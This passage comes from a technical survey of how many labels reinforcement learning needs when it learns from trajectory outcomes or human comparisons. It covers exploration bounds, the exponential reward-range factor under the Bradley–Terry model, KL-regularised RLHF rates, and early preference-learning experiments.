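|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False alternative | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both reward functions fit every run with action b. A learner that fits the rewards first may settle on the false function, and it will then keep choosing b and never see the run that would disprove that function. The loss is only 0.01, but no amount of data removes it. The joint method favours the true rewards because they give a higher value, 0.40 instead of 0.39, so it tries action a.

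The algorithm needs about C·d·H³/ε² trajectories for returns between 0 and 1, or C·d·H⁵/ε² for returns between 0 and H. Here d measures the size of the function classes, and C is the coverability, the coverage number of the best dataset anyone could collect in this environment. In a tabular problem, C is at most SA. According to Chen and colleagues, the bound is about H times the bound for GOLF with a reward at every step.

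The extension to comparisons pairs each new run with a run of the reference policy and, like P-OMLE, maximises an optimistic estimate of the gain over that reference. The rate stays the same except for a factor of 4·exp(2β)/β², which is about 30 for β = 1. Here β measures how sensitive the comparisons are to differences in return, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues hold β fixed, so the best possible run beats the worst with the same probability at every horizon H, and their constant does not grow with H.

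### When the total hides what the steps reveal

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with only two steps and known transitions in which outcome labels are exponentially worse than step rewards. The learner chooses one of a huge number of directions in a d-dimensional space, and one of them, v, is the hidden target. If x measures how closely the chosen direction agrees with v, the two rewards are

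(1 + x + bonus)/3 and (1 − x)/3.

The bonus is zero unless the learner picks v. With step rewards, x indicates how close each choice is to v, so the learner can work out v by trying different directions, and about d²/ε² trajectories are enough. In the total, x cancels, leaving (2 + bonus)/3. Every wrong direction then has the same average label, so the learner can only try the directions one by one.

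With d = 200 and a bonus of 1/3, a policy that misses v earns 0.11 less than the best policy, and the construction allows 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, directions. Finding a policy within 0.1 of the best takes on the order of four million trajectories with step rewards, but with outcome labels it takes roughly as many trajectories as there are directions.

This does not contradict the polynomial guarantee, because each direction leads to a different state and no dataset can cover them all well. The coverability is as large as the number of directions, so the guarantee is exponential too. Step rewards avoid the problem because their simple form lets the learner generalise from a few directions to all the others. The results on outcome labels differ in these respects:

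| Problem | Coverage of single steps | How the steps combine | Cost of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, noisy labels (Ren and Xie) | Good | Sum | A factor of H |
| Fixed data, exact labels (Jia and colleagues) | Good | Sum | At most powers of H |
| Exploration (Chen and colleagues) | Good coverage possible | Sum | At most about a factor of H |
| Hidden direction (Chen and colleagues) | Exponentially poor | Sum in which x cancels | Exponential in d |
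| All-success (Ren and Xie) | Good | Product | Exponential in H |

All of these learners see the states and actions in each trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* cites a 2026 result for learners that see only the total reward and not the trajectory. Their worst-case regret must grow exponentially with H, even when the total is simply the sum of the rewards at each step.

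Good coverage of single steps is hard to get in text generation. Jia and colleagues point out that the state contains the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The argument about recombining routes therefore doesn't apply, and covering single steps is as hard as covering whole responses. If the model that produced the data gives each token of the best 100-token response a probability of 90 per cent, it writes that response about once in 38,000 attempts, so C is about 38,000.

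A learner can do without such coverage if a trajectory's total reward has a simple form. For example, REGIME could learn from whole trajectories without an exponential amount of data because their returns were weighted sums of known features. The bonus in the hidden-direction problem does not have this form because it depends on x through a ReLU.

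## Why large reward differences make comparisons uninformative

Most of the RLHF bounds so far contain 1/α or its square, where α is the smallest slope of the preference curve. Bounds for known or observed rewards have no such factor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/α grows like exp(R), where R is the reward range. When people compare whole trajectories, R can grow with the horizon, and the factor then grows exponentially with the horizon.

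Large reward ranges are realistic for language models. When a question has a single correct answer, people prefer it to a wrong one almost every time, and a 99.9 per cent preference rate corresponds to a reward difference of 6.9.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied XPO, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to DPO and compares each new response with one from a fixed reference model. Their bound on the loss contains exp(2R), so the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given loss grows as exp(4R). They remark that exponential dependence on the reward range is "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and that all earlier guarantees have it. Later researchers took this as a conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

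### What a weak comparison partner hides

An example from Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, shows where the factor comes from. There are three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of R, R − 2 and 0. For R = 10, the Bradley–Terry model gives:

| Comparison | Chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|
| A with C | 99.995% |
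| B with C | 99.966% |
| A with B | 88% |

A loses to C about once in 22,000 comparisons and B about once in 3,000. A learner that compares A and B only with C has to tell them apart by these rare losses. Even after 10,000 comparisons of each, A has fewer losses than B only about 90 per cent of the time. If the learner compares A directly with B, the majority of just five comparisons favours A almost 99 per cent of the time.

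Li and Yan prove that a fixed comparison partner can keep a learner in this position for a long time. Suppose the reference model nearly always produces C, and produces A and B once each in 11,000 attempts. As long as A and B have won every comparison with C, an optimistic learner gives both the highest possible reward and picks them equally often. With probability at least 1/64, this lasts for about exp(R)/2 rounds, or 11,000 for R = 10. That probability is small because it covers the whole period. A direct calculation gives the learner about a 69 per cent chance of still being stuck after 1,000 rounds. While stuck, the learner loses about 1 in reward per round compared with always choosing A, if the KL penalty is weak.

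Comparing two responses of similar quality doesn't help if the algorithm needs to learn about a third. In another of Li and Yan's examples, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The algorithm VPO draws both responses from its current policy. If its first pair leaves out the good response, VPO's estimates for the two bad ones remain optimistic and it keeps comparing them with each other, which gives it no information about how they compare with the good one. If the largest reward the algorithm allows for is ten times the weight of the KL penalty, there is at least a 16 per cent chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds.

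### With few options, the factor is avoidable

An earlier result already implies that a learner can avoid the exponential factor when there is a single prompt and a small set of responses. One option's margin over another is its chance of winning a comparison between them, minus 1/2. With Saha and Gaillard's version of Sparring, the best of K options has a total margin of at most about 4√(KT) over the options the learner picks in T rounds.

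Under the Bradley–Terry model, margins convert to rewards at a modest cost. The curve bends downwards for positive differences, so between 0 and R it lies above the straight line that joins its values at those two points. For large R, a reward shortfall is therefore at most about 2R times the margin. The average shortfall is then at most about 8R√(K/T), which falls to ε after

64·R²K/ε² comparisons.

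With three responses, R = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 19,000 comparisons. The learner only has to find out that A is better than C, not how much better. Estimating the size of such a difference took 15,000 comparisons in the section on single options.

Li and Yan obtain a similar guarantee for an optimistic algorithm that compares a response from its previous policy with one from its current policy. Without a KL penalty, its regret for K responses is about (K^1.5·R^1.5 + K²R)·√T. With a penalty of weight β, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε^(2+β) instead of 1/ε². They conjecture that removing the exponential factor unavoidably leads to a slower rate of this kind.

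Neither result is directly useful for text, where K is enormous. A practical learner has to generalise from the responses people have judged to those they haven't, and across prompts.

### How SE-POPO replaces its comparison partner

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address this case with an algorithm called SE-POPO. It uses a comparison partner that stays fixed for a while and is then replaced by a better one:

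1. Use the reference model as the first partner.
2. For each new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and one from the partner, and ask which is better.
3. Update the policy. As in DPO, it should make people's recorded choices probable, but it also gets a bonus for a high estimated win rate against the partner.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, make the average of the policies so far the new partner. Repeat this for about R intervals and return the last average.

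The bonus in step 3 differs from the one in XPO, which encourages optimism about the reward itself. Within an interval, SE-POPO's goal is only to win about as often against the partner as the best policy would. The learner does not have to convert win rates into rewards, so the guarantee for one interval has no factor of 1/α.

A high win rate against a weak partner does not make a policy nearly optimal, but it does make it clearly better than the partner. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10 and each interval produces a response whose win rate is within five percentage points of the best possible. Starting from a partner with a reward of 0, the rewards develop as follows:

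| Interval | Partner's reward | Win rate of the best response | Reward of the response found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | at least 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 99.9% | at least 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 98.4% | at least 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 81.4% | at least 9.7 |

Estimating the win rate to within five percentage points takes only about 100 comparisons. Guaranteeing a reward of 9.7 with the original partner would require estimating the win rate to within 0.0016 percentage points, which takes about 200,000 comparisons.

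The proof relies on the same effect. If a response is at most 1 better than the partner, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. If it is more than 1 better, the next partner improves by a constant amount, which can happen only about R times. Altogether, SE-POPO finds an ε-optimal policy with about

d·R⁷·log|𝓡|/ε² comparisons,

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features that determine people's preferences. The factors that depend on R compare as follows, without constants:

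| Reward range R | R⁷ (SE-POPO) | 1/α² | exp(4R) (XPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 | 55 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 23,000 | 485 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 485 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

For ranges between about 2 and 6.6, R⁷ is larger than 1/α², so the polynomial bound improves on every exponential bound only when the range is large.

### An assumption that may hide the exponential

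The theorem assumes that the *probability* of preferring one response to another is a weighted sum of d known features. When there are only a few responses, this assumption can be met by giving each pair its own feature. Most of the theory, including REGIME's, instead assumes that the *reward* is a weighted sum of features. The preference probability is then the logistic function of a weighted sum, so it generally doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

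Chen and colleagues extend their result to other preference models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity, which might itself be exponential in R. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the ordinary eluder dimension must grow with 1/α when the logistic function is applied to a weighted sum.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run into the same difficulty in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a follow-up to SE-POPO. They also replace the comparison partner at intervals, and they add a bonus for pairs that differ from the ones people have already judged. They assume linear rewards, and the theoretical size of the bonus contains a factor that grows exponentially with the limit on the reward weights. In practice, they set the size from past data instead.

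SE-POPO therefore shows that the number of comparisons needed does not always grow exponentially with the reward range, even when the learner generalises between responses. It does not establish whether this growth can be avoided when rewards are linear in known features.

### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, using an existing reward model instead of human judges. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus.

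| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SE-POPO came first in each row, but its lead over XPO in the first two is less than one percentage point. The third row uses a different judge from training. All three methods ran at one reward scale, so the experiment does not test whether the number of comparisons grows polynomially or exponentially with R. The implemented algorithm also drops part of the bonus to save computing time, and this slightly favours longer responses.

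A separate test compared the choices of partner more directly. It used iterative DPO and drew either both responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the initial model. By the third round, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2 per cent with both responses from the latest policy and 89.4 per cent with the initial model as partner. The average rewards differed much more, at about −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The table appears to swap these two averages, but the text and the main results support this order.) The three-response example would lead us to expect this, since a policy can beat a weak partner nearly every time and still have a lot to learn.

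### Why both responses have to be good

Two algorithms from September 2026 choose which responses to compare more finely, pair by pair. GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, picks both responses together, looking for a pair with a high total estimated reward whose difference in reward is still uncertain. Comparing a response with itself earns no uncertainty bonus, because that difference is certainly zero.

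In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the best response to depend on the prompt. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the response with the highest estimated reward. It then picks a second response that also has a high estimated reward, or for which some plausible reward function gives a very different reward difference between the two responses than the estimate does.

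Their analysis explains why the second response's quality matters even if users will only see the first. If both responses are within 0.5 of the best reward, their rewards differ by at most 0.5, and the preference curve has a slope of at least 0.235 there, close to its maximum of 0.25. If only the first response is good, the difference can be as large as R, where the curve is almost flat.

The proof divides the rounds into two groups according to how accurately the learner had estimated the difference in reward between the two responses. If the estimates were accurate, both responses were nearly optimal and the comparison was informative. If they were inaccurate, the comparison might have taught the learner very little, but the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T. For linear rewards with d features, the regret is about

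d√(RT) + d²R²/α².

As in GINOP's bound, the exponential factor appears only in a term that does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. The first term depends on d and T in the same way as the best possible rate for observed rewards, but with d = 10 and R = 10, it exceeds the second term only after about 2 × 10²² rounds, compared with about five trillion for GINOP.

The two papers cite lower bounds only for the first term, so it remains unclear whether linear rewards require an exponential number of early comparisons. Bounds for observed rewards have no such term.

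These guarantees also treat each response as a single decision. Chen and colleagues leave token-by-token generation and longer conversations to future work. In an environment that involves chance, choosing two equally good policies may not be enough to make comparisons informative, because luck can give the trajectories people compare very different returns.

### Why a fixed dataset cannot do the same

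SE-POPO can compare good responses with each other because it collects comparisons after it has found some. A fixed dataset whose responses all came from a weak initial model rarely pairs two good responses.

Suppose the initial model produces A and B one per cent of the time each and C otherwise. One pair in 5,000 compares A with B, so getting the five comparisons needed to separate them takes about 25,000 labels. If A and B each appear 0.1 per cent of the time, it takes about 2.5 million. In the dataset of 25,000 labels, A and B are each compared with C about 490 times, but with R = 10 they will most likely win every time and so give no sign of which is better.

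If the dataset has no comparisons of A with B at all, the learner really does need exponentially many labels. B loses to C only about once in exp(R − 2) comparisons, and until that happens the learner can't tell B from A. A pessimistic learner avoids C but still has to guess between A and B, for an average loss of 1. The number of labels needed in this example grows like exp(R), whereas the 1/α² in the upper bounds grows like exp(2R), because the proofs use too high an estimate of the noise in the labels.

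A dataset can avoid this problem if both responses in each comparison come from strong models. But once training produces a policy much better than those models, the dataset has no comparisons between responses as good as the policy's, so people have to compare new ones.

### Comparing single actions

For tasks with many steps, Zhan and colleagues propose changing the question people are asked, instead of changing which trajectory is used for comparison. In REGIME-action, a variant of REGIME, people see a state and two possible actions and say which action is better, assuming that the best policy is followed afterwards.

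The relevant reward difference is then the difference between the two actions' advantages under the best policy. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for a mistake. If no mistake lowers the total reward by more than B, two advantages can differ by at most B, even when the returns of whole trajectories differ by far more.

REGIME-action works through the steps of the task one at a time:

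1. Find two policies whose actions at this step differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered.
2. Run the first policy up to this step and record the state it reaches.
3. Draw one action from each policy in that state, and save the pair for people to judge.
4. Once people have judged the pairs for all steps, fit the advantages by maximum likelihood and choose the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state.

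The number of labels per step is about d²/(α²ε²), ignoring powers of H, where α is now the smallest slope for differences up to B instead of R. In a 20-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step, whole trajectories can differ by 20, which makes 1/α² about 2 × 10¹⁷. If a robot can recover from any wrong move while losing at most 2 in total reward, 1/α² for action comparisons is about 91. Multiplying by 20, because people judge every step separately, raises this to only about 1,800.

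The saving disappears if one mistake can ruin the whole run. For example, if a robot can fall off a cliff at the first step, B is as large as the total reward. The guarantee also assumes that advantages are weighted sums of known features and that transitions are known, although Zhan and colleagues say reward-free exploration could replace the second assumption.

The hardest requirement to meet may be the one on the human judges. To compare two chess moves in this way, a person has to know how the game would go with perfect play after each move. Someone who prefers the move that wins a piece immediately is judging something closer to the reward of a single step, but REGIME-action would treat that answer as a judgement about the rest of the game.

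## Staying close to a reference model

Most of the guarantees so far concern only a policy's reward. Language-model training usually also penalizes the policy's distance from a reference model, as in the derivation of DPO. This penalty changes which policy is best and how much data the learner needs to find it.

### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

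J(π) = average reward − β·KL(π‖μ),

where μ is the reference model and KL(π‖μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. (Most papers on the subject write η for 1/β.) The best policy, which DPO takes as its starting point, is

π\*(y) = μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does as well, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result into J. Then μ cancels, leaving

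J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The KL divergence between two policies is never negative, and it is zero only if they are the same. So π\* is the unique best policy, and any other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π\*) lower.

With the penalty, as without it, a learner that knows the reward needs no further data for single-turn text, so RLHF uses all its labels to learn the reward. A learner that knows the reward only has to compute π\* or sample from it. It can sample by drawing a response y from the reference model, accepting it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and drawing again if the response is rejected. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this takes at most exp(1/β) draws on average, which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1.

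### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the reference model writes two responses, X and Y, equally often. X has a reward that is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.5. The best policy picks X with probability σ(0.1/0.5), or 55 per cent. A learner that wrongly estimates the rewards as equal picks each response half the time. It gets 0.0050 less reward than the best policy, but its penalty is 0.0025 lower, so it loses 0.0025 overall. Without the penalty, a learner that wrongly estimates Y as better always picks Y and loses 0.1.

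For two responses, an error of e in the estimated reward difference causes a loss of at most e²/(8β), so halving the error divides the maximum loss by four. The loss is quadratic because the error shifts the policy's probabilities by an amount proportional to at most e/β, and each unit of misplaced probability adds at most e to the loss. Without a penalty, a tiny error can move all the probability to the wrong response, so the loss can be as large as e.

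When two rewards are nearly equal, n comparisons estimate their difference with a variance of about 4/n. The expected loss under the penalty is then at most about 1/(2βn). Without the penalty, it can reach about 0.34/√n for the least favourable reward difference. The numbers of comparisons needed are:

| Expected loss ε | With the penalty, β = 0.5 | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 |
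| 0.01 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

With β = 0.05, the numbers in the middle column would be ten times larger, and the penalty would reduce the number of comparisons needed only for ε below about 0.01.

### A second round of labels

Earlier analyses of the penalised problem, including the one for XPO, ignored this curvature and arrived at the usual 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that the correct rate for small ε is 1/ε. If there are N candidate reward functions, every method needs at least on the order of

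log N/(βε) or log N/ε² labels,

whichever is smaller. The first is smaller when ε is below β. The same lower bound holds for numerical ratings and for comparisons, so the penalty does not favour one kind of feedback over the other.

Their upper bound starts from a general version of the two-response calculation. The loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the reward, where the average is over responses from a policy somewhere between the learned one and the best one. At first the learner has no data from such a policy, so it collects labels in two stages:

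1. Draw m responses from the reference model, have people rate them, and fit a reward function.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward function and the penalty.
3. Draw n responses from this intermediate policy and have people rate them too.
4. Fit the reward function again to all the ratings, and compute the final policy.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error for every response down to about β. The policies between the learned one and the best one then use no response more than e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the intermediate policy does, so the data from the second stage cover them. In total, this takes about

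(D²/β² + 1/(βε))·log N labels.

The coverage measure D² is the largest factor by which the squared difference between two candidate reward functions on a single response can exceed its average over the reference model's responses, after allowing for constant shifts. With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, each stage needs 10,000 labels, ignoring log N. If coverage multiplied the second term instead, the total would be a million. Zhao and colleagues get such a product, C/(βε), when they assume coverage C only for policies near the reference model.

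The version for comparisons has the same structure. If rewards lie between 0 and B, its bound has a factor of e^B where the bound for ratings has B², again because the preference curve is flat at its ends. For B = 1, the factor is about 2.7 instead of 1, and for B = 10 it is about 22,000 instead of 100.

In a simulation with five possible responses and simulated comparisons, collecting half the data from the intermediate policy gave a much smaller loss than collecting all of it from the reference model. Training has to pause for human comparisons only between the two stages.

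### Logarithmic regret from observed rewards

The quadratic loss also changes how regret grows when the learner improves its policy after every label. If the squared reward error after t rounds is about 1/t, the losses over T rounds add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)/β, or about log T/β. Without the penalty, losses of about 1/√t add up to about 2√T. Over a million rounds, these sums are about 14/β and 2,000.

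Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for a learner that observes rewards. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward of each response and then uses the closed-form optimum for the result. Its regret is about

(d/β)·log N·log T,

where d is a version of the eluder dimension. They extend the result to tasks with many steps and unknown transitions. They also write that techniques from dueling bandits would extend it to comparisons, but do not carry this out.

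In tasks with many steps, the penalty can also reduce the number of trajectories that a learner with a known reward needs. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits the first 1/ε rate to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues, whose tabular bound is about H⁵S²A/(βε) trajectories. In the first section's example of 20 states, five actions and ten steps, with β = 1, this bound is lower than the standard H³SA/ε² only if ε is less than 1/2,000.

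### Greedy sampling from comparisons

Bonuses for uncertainty are expensive to compute for large models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can do without them, even if it receives only comparisons. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
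2. Ask which is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Make the closed-form optimum for this reward function the next policy.

A greedy learner usually risks abandoning a good response that loses its first few comparisons, because those losses give it a low estimated reward. The penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy of the closed form uses a response more than exp(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. The reference model also supplies one response in every round, so the data gradually cover every response the best policy might need. Even if the reference model's responses are weak, comparing against them does little harm, because rewards that differ by at most 1 keep comparisons on the steep part of the preference curve.

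Under the Bradley–Terry model, the regret is of order exp(1/β)·d·log(NT), ignoring further factors of β. The same order holds for general preferences, where people's choices need not follow any reward. The goal is then to find the equilibrium of a game between two policies that are both subject to the penalty. This equilibrium is a penalised version of the von Neumann winner. The loss measures how much worse than the equilibrium a policy does against its toughest opponent.

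Wu and colleagues also apply the greedy method to a fixed dataset. Their guarantee requires a multiple of C·log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover the reference model's responses. The multiple grows very quickly as the penalty weakens:

| β | Multiple under Bradley–Terry | Multiple for general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 2.3 billion |
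| 0.1 | 79 billion | 2 × 10³⁹ |

In simulations with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than algorithms with a bonus. The simulations do not show what happens when the penalty is weak.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound. This matters for neural reward models, for which that dimension can be exponentially large. With observed rewards, greedy sampling has a regret of about

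(1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(NT),

and they extend the result to comparisons under both preference models. For rewards, the bound beats that of KL-UCB roughly when exp(2/β) is smaller than d. With d = 1,000, this means β above about 0.29. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is 485 million, and the bonus gives the better guarantee.

### How the learner's own responses improve coverage

In the two-stage method, the intermediate policy produces more useful data than the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that this effect can continue over many rounds of on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, people compare them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new batch.

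Suppose the logarithm of the policy is linear in known features, apart from normalisation, with weights of total size at most R. Let C measure how poorly a policy that far from the best one may cover the responses that matter. About C comparisons are enough to bring the policy closer to the best one. The improved policy writes relevant responses more often, so the next batch of the same size is more informative and the error shrinks again. Leaving out constants and factors for the number of features, learning weights to within ε takes

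C/ε² comparisons from the reference model, or
the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) on-policy comparisons.

The first expression is a lower bound for any method that uses only pairs from the reference model. In the worst case, C is about exp(R). With R = 10, so that C is about 22,000, and β = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Error in the weights ε | Largest penalised loss | Reference model only | On-policy |
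|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 220 million | 1 million |

The KL divergence between the learned policy and the best one is at most ε², so the penalised loss is at most βε². The 1/ε² in these formulas therefore corresponds to the fast rate, with both methods needing a number of comparisons inversely proportional to the loss. The gain from on-policy data comes from coverage. The figures are useful only for comparing the two methods, because the on-policy guarantee also contains a constant of about 2,800 and several factors of the number of features.

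Kim and colleagues also give a version that finishes in two rounds and needs about dR²/ε² comparisons for d features, whatever the reference model's coverage. It measures error slightly differently. The learner draws half of each batch from a distribution that covers all feature directions and can be computed before training. This requires known features, as REGIME's choice of pairs does, and also requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

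When training is repeated, the penalty must still measure distance from the original reference model. If each round instead penalises distance from the previous policy, the closed-form policy gains another factor of exp(r/β) each round. For two responses that the reference model writes equally often, with rewards that differ by 1 and β equal to 1, one round gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73 per cent, and ten rounds give it 99.995 per cent. The policy eventually writes only the response with the highest estimated reward, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

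### Other penalties

The proofs above use the closed form that comes with the KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the quadratic loss does not depend on it. Any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, limits how far an estimation error can shift the policy. Their learner receives comparisons, and cyclic preferences are allowed. With d features, greedy sampling has a regret of about

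d⁴·(log T)²/(βc) or d²·√(T/c),

whichever is smaller, where c measures how well the available responses cover the features. Neither expression grows exponentially in 1/β. But with d = 5, c = 0.2 and β = 1, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about 500 million rounds, ignoring constants.

The choice of penalty matters more for a fixed dataset. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, the number of labels needed must grow in proportion to how poorly the data cover the best policy. For a class of more strongly curved penalties, the number is of order 1/(βε) regardless of coverage. The results cover ratings and extend to comparisons.

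The chi-squared divergence is one such penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is β/2 times the average of (π(y)/μ(y) − 1)² over the reference model's responses, the best policy uses no response more than 1 + 1/β times as often as the reference model does. At β = 0.1, the limit is 11 times, compared with up to 22,000 times under the KL penalty. The best policy therefore can't rely on responses that are almost absent from data the reference model produced.

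A third option, the forward KL penalty, swaps the policy and the reference model in the KL formula. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) finds that this penalty also gives a 1/ε rate if the data cover a single suitable policy.

### When no candidate reward is correct

All these guarantees assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption for a learner that observes rewards. If the closest candidate is off by at most ζ for every prompt and response, the regret grows by an extra

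T·ζ²/β,

up to a constant. This term is linear in T, so more labels cannot remove the loss. With ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the learner may lose about 0.025 in every round. Here too the penalty makes the effect of the error quadratic. Without it, the general argument from the first section allows a loss of up to 2ζ, or 0.1.

The result requires the error to be small on every response, including those the reference model almost never generates. Hong and colleagues point out that a KL penalty may not protect the policy if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses have very large errors. They leave comparisons to future work.

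### Weak penalties and the original goal

The fast rate applies to the penalised objective, which needs less data partly because it is an easier goal. In the two-response example, the best penalised policy picks the better response only 55 per cent of the time. Reaching the highest reward requires a weaker penalty, which brings back the slower rate.

If the policy with the highest reward has a KL divergence of K from the reference model, the penalty lowers the reward by at most βK. Setting β = ε/(2K) limits this loss to ε/2. Finding a policy within ε/2 of the penalised optimum then takes on the order of 2/(βε) labels, which equals 4K/ε². For example, if the reference model writes the best response once in 1,000 attempts, K is 6.9. With ε = 0.01, β must be about 0.0007, and the learner needs about 280,000 labels, leaving out log N. The guarantee for greedy sampling would be useless at this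 setting, because it contains exp(1/β), a number with about 600 digits.

Ji and colleagues determine where the rate changes, up to logarithms, for observed rewards and a single prompt, with K again the number of responses. The regret is about K·(log T)²/β if β is above √(K/T), and about √(KT) if it is below. With ten responses and a million rounds, the change comes at β = 0.003. The logarithms can still outweigh the benefit at larger values of β. At β = 0.1, the first formula gives 19,000, while √(KT) is 3,200. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalised objective may not be optimal for reward alone, where the lower bound remains 1/ε².

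For a fixed set of n ratings, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) finds a similar change in rate. The loss first falls as 1/√n, as in the √(d/n) rate for a fixed set of comparisons. It falls as 1/n only once n exceeds the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt times C/β², where C is the coverage of the best policy. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, C = 5 and β = 0.1, the faster rate begins at about 500,000 ratings.

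Kim and colleagues report that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(1/β) would then range from about 22,000 to about 10⁴³. The strength of the penalty depends on the reward range divided by β, so it cannot be judged from β alone. SE-POPO's polynomial bound removes the exponential caused by a flat preference curve, but it does not solve this problem, because exp(1/β) measures how far the best policy can move from the reference model.

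## Label counts in experiments

The guarantees in the previous sections require between a few hundred labels and a number of labels with hundreds of digits. Experiments have succeeded with 700 to several hundred thousand labels. However, an experiment can measure the effect of having to learn the reward only if it also trains a second learner on the true reward. Few experiments do this, and the clearest is from 2017.

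### Robots and Atari games with a true-reward control

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots to move and a program to play Atari games. A person took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better one. Meanwhile, a policy gradient algorithm trained on the current reward model, which in most runs averaged three neural networks. The system mostly showed people pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed.

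The control used the same kind of algorithm but received the true reward after every step, so it was a learner with observed rewards. In a third condition, a program answered the comparisons without error by looking up the true reward of each clip. The results with these synthetic labels, relative to the control, were:

| Task | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Nearly equal with 700 labels, slightly better with 1,400 |
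| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly equal in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but a clear improvement over the start |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as with the true reward |

People gave 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. On most games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but it beat the control on Enduro. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

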